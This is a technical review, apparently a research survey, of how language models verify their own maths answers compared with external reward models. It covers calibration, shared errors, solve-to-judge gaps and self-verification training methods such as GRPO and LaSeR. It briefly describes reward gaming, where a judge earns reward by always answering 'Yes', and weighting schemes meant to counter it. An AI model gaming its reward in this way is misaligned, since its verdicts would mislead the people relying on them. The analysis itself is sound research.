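Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They didn't try this during training, but a similar correction helped when they moved the judge from maths to programming. Only 74% of the programming answers it scored above 0.9 were right, and recalibrating with a hundred labelled examples lowered its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The remaining error may be because a judge that can't run code misses some bugs.

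### Which judge the shift favours

Under distribution shift, the judge whose training answers most resemble the ones it scores has an advantage. In Xiong's experiment, neither judge had this advantage on the new policy's answers, because both had learned from the original policy's answers.

When nobody plans to update the judge, an external model has the advantage because it can be trained on answers from many policies, and training the policy can't change the judge's weights. The calibrated judge did well without training on any answers from the policy it scored, though its size probably helped. If the policy is trained against the judge's score, an external judge also makes problems easier to notice, because its scores can change only if the answers do.

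A self-judge has the advantage when the policy changes quickly and an answer key is available, mostly because it saves training and running a second model. Reinforcement learning produces new labelled answers at every step, and the policy can learn to judge them as it goes, with a buffer of recent answers if necessary. Singh's judges gained 4.1 points from newer answers, which gives a rough idea of how much this could help, though those judges compared pairs and were external. The same labels could also update a separate ORM. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that keeps adapting to the current policy's responses, which made training faster than with a frozen one.

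If the policy moves on to a subject the answer key doesn't cover, neither judge gets new labels automatically. A hundred or so labelled answers may be enough to correct either judge's scores, but they won't enable it to detect mistakes it can't already recognise. Detecting those depends more on how capable the judge is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the policy.

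## Testing whether capacity or shared errors are to blame

Xiong and colleagues blamed limited capacity for the 1.7-point gap in true negative rate (TNR) between their self-judge and the ORM on the same answers. "Limited capacity" can mean that the model is too small to judge well, that solving and judging compete for the same weights, or that the model has the knowledge for a correct verdict but doesn't use it when judging. Another possible cause, which Xiong's team did not name, is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the policy and therefore accepts them as correct.

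These explanations call for different remedies, and each has its own test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too small | Train judges of several sizes on the same labels | Larger judges are more accurate on the same answers |
| Solving and judging compete | Compare a model trained on both tasks with one trained only to judge, and with one that has separate weights for judging | The model trained on both tasks is the worst judge |
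| The judge doesn't use what it knows | Have the model solve the same problems it judges | It misjudges answers to problems it can solve |
| The judge shares the policy's mistakes | Have equally accurate judges from other model families score the same answers | They reject errors that the self-judge accepts |

Small model size alone can't explain the 1.7-point difference, because it would limit an ORM of the same size just as much. But it could explain why both judges accepted about one in eight of the original policy's wrong answers and rejected a third of its correct ones.

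### Varying the size of the judge

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes two verifiers, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same 31,701 labelled solutions with the same "Yes" or "No" target. Comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size, but the smaller one is a Qwen2.5 model and the larger one is a Qwen3 model, so any difference in accuracy could also come from the newer model's better pretraining.

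A model's poor score doesn't prove that it is too small, because the training method may be the cause. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose the better of two stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter judge. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model matched those labels 60.0% of the time. Imitating a larger model's written reasoning raised this to 64.7%, whereas reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised it to 83.2% without changing the model's size.

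Raychev and colleagues also used judges of up to 14 billion parameters to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. Among the judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger ones produced better policies, and the gains continued past the size of the policy. A self-judge can't benefit from this because it is the same size as the policy. But the task was creative writing, which has no single correct answer, so the effect of judge size may differ in maths.

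For some tasks, a model seems to need a minimum size before its judgments are useful. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2 models solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles and judge their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the solutions it approved raised accuracy by 17 points. The same filter changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This is surprising, since checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Song's team suspects that the smaller models had seen plenty of maths checking in pretraining but little Sudoku checking.

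None of those models had been trained as judges. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested whether such training would help models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 solutions to a problem, and a judge built on the same model scored them. The judges learned to imitate either GPT-4o mini's written checks or the step scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

The trained judges still missed simple mistakes. In one example, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The solution gives a total of 250 instead of 260, but the judge's written check describes all the calculations as accurate. Competition for weights probably doesn't explain these misses, because each kind of judging had its own *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model.

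A simpler experiment suggested that arithmetic was a source of the errors. Kang and colleagues asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to check sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell steadily as the sums got longer, but letting it write and run code removed most of the drop. They then added code execution to the judge. The model writes code to recheck a solution's calculations, and any solution that fails scores zero. The rest keep their usual scores.

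They also varied the size of the judge that gave those usual scores, while the code-writing model stayed at 1 billion parameters. These are the gains in final accuracy from adding the code check:

| Size of the scoring judge | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +2.7 | +5.2 |
| 3 billion | +2.0 | +4.2 |
| 8 billion | +1.5 | +4.0 |

Larger judges needed the code less, so size matters. But on MATH, the smallest judge with code beat the largest one without it. The small judge mostly lacked one particular skill, which the code supplied with less compute than seven billion extra parameters would take. The code lowered accuracy on geometry, though, and didn't help with the hardest problems.

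Kang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on memory, using the example of a judge that must decide whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. They argue that a judge learning from examples has to memorise an amount of information proportional to M³, while a judge with a calculator has to memorise none. For three-digit numbers, M³ is a billion. Their argument overstates the difficulty of addition, because a model that has learned to carry digits doesn't need a table of sums.

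The argument fits facts better, since they can't be derived from a rule. On history questions from MMLU-Pro, the 1-billion-parameter model's trained judge reached 27.3% accuracy, slightly below the 28.0% of a plain majority vote. Checking claims against retrieved Wikipedia pages raised accuracy to 32.7%. Documents written by GPT-4o raised it to 38.7%, though some of them may have revealed the answer.

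### Whether solving and judging compete

If the two tasks compete, a model that learns both should judge worse than one that only learns to judge. Both models need the same judging examples and the same number of passes through them. Otherwise, the joint model may do worse because it was trained less on judging.

A separate adapter for judging makes the test sharper. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) describes such a judge for a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing one token after another. The judge's score for a text s is

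$$v(s) = \sigma\big(\text{MLP}(\bar h)\big), \qquad h = f_{W + \Delta W}(s)$$

where W is the policy's frozen weights, ΔW is the adapter, h̄ is the average of the network's final-layer outputs and MLP is a small scoring network. The adapter and the scoring network add about 1% to the number of parameters. Since W never changes, learning to judge can't affect how the policy answers, and the adapter can still reshape the network's internal representation for judging. If this kind of judge matched a fully separate ORM and beat a jointly trained model, competition would be the likely cause of the joint model's errors.

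Most published comparisons of joint and separate training don't find the trade-off we would expect if solving and judging competed for a model's capacity. In 2024, *Generative Verifiers* reported that adding correct solutions to a verifier's training data improved its verdicts. More recently, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that a model rewarded only for judging its own answers correctly learned to solve problems about as well as one trained to solve them.

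Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, compared a joint model directly with a separate judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning to solve maths and coding problems and to rank responses by quality. For a ranking, the reward was Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The separate judge only learned to rank. These are the scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses:

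| Category | Separate judge | Joint model, equal data | Joint model, double ranking data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.65 | 94.69 | 95.81 |
| Chat Hard | 63.82 | 73.68 | 71.82 |
| Safety | 86.89 | 87.36 | 85.95 |
| Reasoning | 86.84 | 84.88 | 87.67 |
| Mean | 83.55 | 85.15 | 85.31 |

The paper emphasises the joint model's lead of 85.15 to 83.55. Almost all of that lead comes from Chat Hard, which contains deliberately tricky comparisons. On Reasoning, the category closest to judging whether an answer is correct, the separate judge scored 2 points higher than the joint model trained on equal data and 0.8 points lower than the joint model trained on twice as much ranking data. Differences this small could easily change with another training run. The results are therefore stronger evidence that learning to solve problems doesn't harm a model's judging than that it improves it.

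It's also unclear whether practice at solving problems raised the mean. Another version was trained to rank and to follow open-ended instructions, without any maths or coding problems, and scored 84.70.

The joint model's own problem-solving didn't consistently suffer either. When Lu, Wang and colleagues trained on all three kinds of data, the Qwen2.5 model scored 16.46% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 12.08% for a policy trained with the separate judge. With a Qwen3 model of 8 billion parameters, the order reversed, 21.25% to 22.50%. (The abstract pairs the 85.15 on RewardBench with 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. These scores come from different models, and the one that scored 85.15 on RewardBench scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval.)

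These results make competition a less likely explanation for Xiong's 1.7 points, but they don't rule it out. RewardBench tests judges on other models' responses, and its pairs have no acceptance threshold. Xiong's team also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and their model got slightly worse at first attempts when it learned to judge and revise. Giving their self-judge a separate adapter would test this more directly.

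### Problems a judge can solve but misjudges

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, looked for knowledge that models have but don't use. They asked each model to solve problems from three benchmarks and, separately, to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to each one. On average, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the wrong response for 37.3% of the problems it could solve. They call this the solve-to-judge gap.

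In one example, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. The model solved this correctly, but when judging, it preferred a response that halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and answered 4, and it criticised the response that answered 10.

A gap of 37.3% sounds decisive, but it needs a comparison, because a model that guessed would be wrong 50% of the time. The useful comparison is with problems the model *couldn't* solve. Sun's team doesn't report that figure, but their overall accuracies imply it:

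| Benchmark | Problems solved | Right verdict if solved | Right verdict if not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 52.7% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| MATH | 66.0% | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| GPQA | 32.0% | 55.5% | 48.9% |

On MATH, the model judged answers no better on problems it could solve than on problems it couldn't. This is stronger evidence than the gap itself that the model has knowledge it doesn't use when judging. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is less informative because each question has four options. A model that knew only 9% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 32%. About 70% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, so it would have no knowledge of those answers to use when judging.

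Sun and colleagues also put the correct answer in the judge's prompt, which raised accuracy on MATH from 66.8% to 94.1%. The model could therefore usually recognise the right response when given the answer, and its difficulty was in working out the answer while judging.

These results also help separate the effect of model size from the effect of how well a model uses its knowledge. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model misjudged 33.7% of the problems it could solve, and the 32-billion-parameter version misjudged 25.3%. A different 7-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning, misjudged only 15.3%, so learning to reason at length reduced the gap more than a fourfold increase in size did.

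The proposed remedy is to make the judge solve the problem first. During reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the model receives half a point if its own solution is correct and another half if its verdict is. Sun and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and together:

| Reward | Judging accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 37.3% |
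| Own solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Judging accuracy here is measured on a wider set of problems with objectively correct answers. Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse judge, so practice at solving problems doesn't improve judging by itself. Such practice helps when the model also has a reason to base its verdict on its solution. Some of the improvement may come from the new prompt, which tells the model to solve the problem first, whereas the 37.3% was measured with an ordinary judging prompt.

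All of these verdicts concern responses the judge was given. But a model judging its own wrong answer has just failed to solve the problem, so it has unused knowledge only if it usually gets that problem right.

Researchers can have the policy answer each problem sixteen times, then group its wrong answers by how often it solved the problem. If the self-judge accepts many wrong answers to problems that the policy solved in twelve of the sixteen attempts, it isn't using the policy's ability to solve them, and solving the problem again should help. If it mostly accepts wrong answers to problems that the policy never solves, solving them again will probably produce the same error.

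The second pattern seems common in medical images. When Jin and colleagues hid the original wrong answer and had the model answer again, the new answer repeated or agreed with the error in 79.0% of cases. A judge that solved the question first would have confirmed most of those mistakes.

Asking the model a narrower question worked better. The model compares its answer with a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish them. It then looks for that detail in a fresh context, without seeing either answer, and the result determines whether its original answer is accepted. This overturned 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. A model can therefore catch some of its own stable errors without any change to its weights, but only a minority of them.

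### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

A large, well-trained judge can still accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this by using the judge's own answers as the answer key for other models, so the judge marks shared mistakes as correct. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family.

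Lu and colleagues, whose study of 37 models introduced verifier gain, tested models that write out a judgement instead. The models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The nine benchmarks are two sets of maths problems, four tests of commonsense or specialist knowledge, and three kinds of generated puzzle: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. None of the models had specific training in judging these answers.

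The main analysis covers the 21 models that had further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

Larger judges were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct answers, but they didn't consistently reject more wrong ones. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers and more from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only accepted answers, was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Better solvers gained no more from judging themselves than weaker solvers did.

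Post-training strengthened the pattern. Lu and colleagues compared the post-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions. Post-training improved problem-solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, but it also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-judging. The same models became better at judging answers from other model families.

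Gains were also larger in maths and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Song's team likewise found little gain on trivia. Qwen2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering by their own verdicts improved accuracy by less than one point at every size. A model that has learned a false fact will usually give it as an answer and then judge it correct.

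Lu and colleagues tested the idea of shared mistakes more directly by measuring how similar two models' solutions were. They used a separate network to convert each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers from policies whose solutions resembled their own, and verifier gain was lower. In the 24 pairs within families, judges also accepted more wrong answers when solutions were more similar, but gain showed no clear trend. The analysis left out self-judging because each model can be paired with itself only once.

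However, two strong models often write similar solutions because both are right, so similar solutions don't necessarily mean shared mistakes. A strong policy also makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for improvement, and its remaining mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. Policy strength could therefore produce at least part of the correlation.

A better measure would use only wrong answers and record the judge's own answer to each problem. If the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers that match its own and 40% of wrong answers to problems where it makes a different mistake, shared errors are making it much less accurate. Comparing problems the judge solves with problems it fails wouldn't be enough, because failing a problem makes it harder to judge any answer to it.

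The best evidence that models are specifically weak at judging their own answers remains the regression by Jin and colleagues, in which all six judges were more likely to accept their own errors. Those results cover only questions about medical images, so the size of the effect may be different in maths.

An external judge doesn't remove the problem completely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

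$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, this is about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Their practical advice is to use a small set of answers with trusted labels to find out which mistakes the judges share, instead of treating agreement as proof.

### Does self-judging improve as models get stronger?

Song and colleagues found that self-judging becomes more useful as models receive more pretraining compute, the total calculation used in pretraining. The 37-model study measured something different, which may be why its results seem to contradict this finding.

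Song's basic measure, the absolute gap, is much the same as verifier gain. It did *not* grow consistently with pretraining compute. What grew was the relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{relative gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\text{accuracy after filtering} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}\right]$$

Suppose a weak model improves from 60% to 63% on every problem, and a strong one from 90% to 93%. The weak model has removed 7.5% of its errors and the strong one 30%, so the relative gap is larger for the strong model even though the absolute gap is three points for both. Song's team also found this trend only with some ways of asking for a verdict, such as having the model reason and then give a score from 1 to 10.

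Their crossed comparison shows why the absolute gain changes so little. It covers four Qwen2 base models on GSM8K, and each cell gives the improvement in points when a judge filters a policy's answers:

| Policy | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

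Larger judges produce larger improvements, but larger policies are harder to improve. When a model judges its own answers, the judge and the policy are the same size, so the two effects roughly cancel as the model grows. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains from self-judging are 0.64, 2.78, 1.97 and 2.28 points.

The 72-billion-parameter judge improves the smallest policy by 21.60 points and itself by only 2.28. This resembles the finding that strong judges help other families more than themselves, but all four models here belong to one family. The gain shrinks steadily as the policy gets larger, with no extra drop when a model judges itself. So some of the difference between self-judging and cross-family judging in the 37-model study probably comes from strong judges evaluating weaker policies, which make more errors that are easier to catch. Song's table includes no judge from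 another family, so we can't tell from it whether the whole family shares certain mistakes.

Lu and colleagues propose another way to reconcile the findings. Song's team studied base models from older families, and the older families in the 37-model study also gained more from judging themselves. Newer reasoning models may gain little because they already check their work while solving. To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They found at least one such phrase in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

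This would also explain why strong solvers accept more of their own wrong answers. If a model corrects the errors it can detect before it finishes, the remaining errors are ones it can't detect, and asking it for another verdict won't help much. The model may be as capable a judge as before, but its TNR falls because the wrong answers that were easy to reject are gone.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Writing "wait" doesn't mean that a model has made a useful check, and the comparison involves only four model families, which differ in many other ways. The explanation also doesn't account for why Qwen2.5 gained less from self-judging after its additional training, since the trained models hardly ever check their work in this way. Better problem-solving or shared mistakes may be the cause there.

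Qwen3 would allow a more direct test, because it can answer with or without extended reasoning. It could answer every problem both ways, then score all the answers alongside an equally accurate judge from another model family. If self-checking during reasoning is the main reason for the small gains, both judges should remove many more wrong answers from the set written without extended reasoning. If shared mistakes are the main reason, the outside judge should reject more wrong answers than Qwen3 does in both sets, at the same true positive rate (TPR).

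## Training the self-judge on its current answers

Xiong and colleagues trained their self-judge on answers from an earlier version of its policy. The most direct remedy is to keep marking the policy's newest answers against the answer key and train the model to predict the marks. This only works if an answer key is available during training. Training a model on its own verdicts without one is a different method with its own risks. Reinforcement learning on maths already uses these marks to reward the policy, so the judge needs no extra labels.

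### Solving and judging in one training run

Zhang and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter self-judge was 87.2% accurate on MATH500, used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, here eight, and each output is compared with the rest of its group. An output with reward r_i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{SD}}$$

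where r̄ is the average reward in the group and SD is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable. Each training step works as follows:

1. For a maths problem, the model writes eight solutions. The checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and all eight go into a buffer with their marks.
2. For a solution from the buffer, the model writes eight checks that each end in "Yes" or "No". A verdict earns a reward if it agrees with the mark.
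3. A single update trains the model on both tasks.
4. The buffer discards solutions that are more than 60 steps old.

Verdict accuracy was similar for all the other buffer time limits the team tried, though longer limits did slightly worse late in training and a 20-step limit was less stable. Within this range, fresher answers helped only a little. Keeping the earliest answers for the whole run would have been a stronger test of whether freshness matters.

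A flat reward of 1 for each right verdict worked poorly. As the policy improves, correct solutions fill the buffer, and a judge can earn most of the reward by always answering "Yes". Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how often the policy solved the problem. If G_c of its G solutions were correct and G_i were wrong, the reward for a verdict is

$$\hat r_v = \begin{cases} 2G_i/G & \text{for "Yes" on a correct solution} \\ 2G_c/G & \text{for "No" on a wrong solution} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

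If six of eight solutions are correct, accepting a correct one earns 2 × 2/8 = 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 2 × 6/8 = 1.5. Over all eight, a perfect judge earns 6, while a judge that always answers "Yes" and one that always answers "No" each earn 3. With the flat reward, the perfect judge would earn 8, the "Yes" judge 6 and the "No" judge 2. The weighting is meant to remove this advantage of being lenient.

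However, these weights mostly cancel in GRPO as the paper describes it. All eight verdicts in a group are about the same solution, so every right verdict in the group earns the same amount. Multiplying the group's rewards by 0.5 or 1.5 also multiplies their standard deviation, which leaves the advantages unchanged. (The 7B run also had fixed penalties for stray code and for verdicts without a written check, which don't scale with the weights, but the model quickly learned to avoid them.)

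The exception is a weight of zero, which occurs when the policy gets a problem right all eight times or wrong all eight times. The judge learns nothing from those solutions, and excluding them does improve the balance between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the policy solves four problems 8, 8, 6 and 2 times out of 8. Overall, 75% of its solutions are correct, but without the first two problems only 50% are. This may be why the weighted reward improved the 7B model's verdicts in the team's own comparison. The correction is still weaker than the formula suggests, and the finished judge was lenient, catching only about 27% of the wrong answers on MATH500 by the earlier estimate.

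Learning to judge didn't make the models worse at solving problems. The 7B model solved 83.6% of MATH500 on its first attempt, compared with 81.4% for a model trained only to solve problems. A 1.5B model scored 87.0% on MATH500 with either kind of training, and did better on the other four benchmarks when it also learned to judge.

### Selecting from 16 samples

Zhang and colleagues then had each policy write 16 solutions per problem and compared three ways of choosing the final answer: a majority vote, a vote weighted by the self-judge's probability of "Yes", and best-of-16 selection, which returned the solution that an external model scored highest.

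| Policy | Benchmark | One answer | Majority vote | External model, best of 16 | Self-judge, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MATH500 | 83.6 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 87.2 |
| 7B | AIME24 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| 7B | AIME25 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| 7B | AMC23 | 63.8 | 71.3 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| 7B | OlympiadBench | 34.8 | 39.1 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| 1.5B | MATH500 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 93.6 |
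| 1.5B | AIME24 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| 1.5B | AIME25 | 31.3 | 36.7 | 33.7 | 37.7 |
| 1.5B | AMC23 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| 1.5B | OlympiadBench | 44.3 | 47.6 | 43.4 | 51.0 |

The self-judge's vote did best in nine of the ten rows. The exception was the 7B policy on AIME25, where a plain majority vote won by 2.7 points.

The paper attributes the external model's poor results to distribution shift, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The only external judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to score individual steps. The comparison also used the two judges' scores differently. The self-judge's scores adjusted a vote that reaches 86.0% on MATH500 without any judge, while the external model's scores selected a single solution. The self-judge therefore added closer to 1.2 points than 2.2 on that benchmark. A vote weighted by the external model's scores would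 have been a fairer comparison.

As more direct evidence of shift, the paper reports the correlation between the external model's scores and correctness on MATH500. It was 0.45 for answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 0.375 for the newly trained 7B policy. With one answer per problem, the difference between the last two is about one standard error. Correlation also depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that separates right from wrong answers equally well for two policies could have a correlation of 0.45 for a policy with half its answers correct and 0.35 for one with 84% correct.

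The 1.5B policy's results show how noisy these comparisons are. Each of its solutions counts as 1 + 0.1·s votes, where s is the probability of "Yes". With 16 samples, an answer that is behind in the vote has at most seven supporters, so the judge can add at most 0.7 votes to it. That is too little to overcome even a one-vote lead, so the judge only breaks ties. The same is true with a coefficient of 0.03, so both settings would choose the same answers from the same samples. Yet the paper reports 92.6% for one and 93.6% for the other on MATH500. The most likely explanation is that the samples differed. If so, rerunning the test can change the result by about a point, and the 7B self-judge's 1.2-point lead is barely larger than that.

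When the coefficient was 1.0, the smaller judge's scores could outweigh the majority, but accuracy fell to 91.0%, the same as a plain vote. The coefficient for the 7B judge was 1.0, and raising it to 3.0 or 5.0 barely reduced accuracy, which suggests the 7B judge's scores were more reliable than the smaller judge's.

### Reading the verdict from the last token

To check an answer, Zhang's models wrote 24% to 35% as many tokens as they used to solve the problem. *LaSeR*, released in October 2025, needs only one extra token because it takes the score from the probabilities the model computes immediately after finishing its answer.

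The derivation starts from the same formula as the implicit reward, but applies it to a verdict token z instead of the whole answer. If a right verdict earns a reward of 1, and training penalises drift from the reference model with strength β_v, the best policy satisfies

$$\hat r(x,y,z) = \beta_v \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)} + \beta_v \log Z(x,y)$$

For whole answers, Z is impractical to compute, but for a single verdict token it is almost exactly 1. The model has just ended its answer, so the reference model gives almost no probability to any verdict. The method makes this probability even smaller by using a token that has no other purpose in text to mean "correct". For the Qwen models, its log-probability under the reference model is always close to −23. Replacing the reference term with this constant gives the score

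$$s = \beta_v\,\big[\log \pi(z_{\text{correct}} \mid x, y) + 23\big]$$

With β_v at 0.1, training pushes the score towards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The token's target probability is therefore e⁻¹³, about two in a million, after a correct answer and e⁻²³, about one in ten billion, after a wrong one. Both probabilities are so small that the token almost never appears in the model's output. A log-probability of −16 gives a score of 0.7, and the judge accepts the answer.

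Training adds the squared error of this score to the usual reinforcement learning loss. It weights the errors so that correct answers and wrong answers have the same total weight. If six of every eight answers in a batch are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.67 and each wrong answer a weight of 2. These weights multiply the loss directly, so they don't cancel out, unlike in GRPO.

The small target probabilities matter because the model's problem-solving deteriorated markedly when the team instead trained it to give the right verdict token a probability near 1. The two tasks compete at that position because the model would normally put nearly all its probability on other tokens after ending an answer. The last-token score avoided this problem, and models trained with it were on average 0.5 to 2.0 points more accurate at solving problems than models trained with GRPO alone.

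### Comparison with a matched external model

Unlike the F1 discussed earlier, the paper's "F1" gives credit for catching wrong answers, because it is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR). For the main 7B policy on MATH500, this score was 87.2 and the self-judge's plain accuracy was 90.1%. Combined with the policy's 82.8% accuracy at solving the problems, these figures imply a TPR of about 92% and a TNR of about 83%. This self-judge is far stricter than Zhang's, although the two judged different policies.

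The version of *LaSeR* published at ICLR 2026 adds a comparison that Xiong's experiment lacked. The team trained an external ORM from the same starting model as the policy, on 500,000 answers by the final policy to the same training problems. The self-judge had learned from roughly as many answers, since its run had 500 steps with eight answers to each of 128 problems. Both judges then scored the same test answers, as did two existing external models:

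| Benchmark | Self-judge (7B) | Matched external ORM (7B) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 87.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| AMC23 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| AIME24 | 64.6 | 73.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| AIME25 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.7 | 77.3 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| Mean | 77.6 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

The matched ORM has a higher mean, but only because of AIME24. On the other four benchmarks, the self-judge averages 80.8 and the ORM 80.1. AIME24 has 30 problems, and the policy is right less than a fifth of the time, so most of the correct answers come from a few problems. These results are the best evidence so far that a self-judge can be about as accurate as an external ORM of the same size when both learn from the current policy's answers, but they come from one training run of each judge on one policy.

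The self-judge scores low on AIME24 because it is too strict, with an implied TPR of about 49% and a TNR of about 96%. A judge that rates every answer to a hard problem low would produce this pattern, so a 0.5 threshold may reject too many correct answers when problems are much harder than usual.

The self-judge does less well at ranking answers to the same problem. Its average AUROC within problems was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the 72-billion-parameter reward model. Both are much better than chance, but they still score a wrong answer above a correct one in more than a quarter of pairs. The self-judge also tended to give longer answers lower scores, with an average rank correlation of −0.42 between length and score within problems. Longer answers are often wrong in maths, so length is a useful clue, but the paper doesn't measure how accurate the self-judge would be without using length.

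Model size still affected the results. A 3-billion-parameter self-judge trained in the same way scored 73.6 on MATH500, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored 89.2 on the same answers. Subjects other than maths were also harder. A 4-billion-parameter model had a within-question AUROC of 0.61 on MMLU-Pro and 0.58 on graduate-level science questions. Its training labels came from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier instead of an exact checker, which may partly explain the low scores.

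### Separating the two tasks

Zhang's method trains solving and judging in the same step. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026) tested whether separating them works better. Its judging data also come from the current policy, but the selection is stricter. The pipeline discards malformed answers and problems the policy never solved, then picks equal numbers of correct and wrong answers across many problems.

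These are the average accuracies at *solving* problems on six maths benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 model:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating between the two tasks did better than combining them in every step at all three sizes, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. This is a reason to separate the tasks if the policy's answers matter most. It doesn't show which schedule produces the best judge, because the paper's main tests of verdicts compare untrained models with models trained on only one of the two tasks.

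In one of those tests, the models judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training the 1.5B model to judge solutions raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems barely changed it, to 46.0%. For the 7B model, the two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy, 69.5% and 68.8%.

After training, adding the 1.5B model's verdicts to a majority vote over 32 samples raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench. Before any training, adding them had lowered accuracy on Minerva Math from 14.3% to 10.7%.

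### When the answer and its score share a reward

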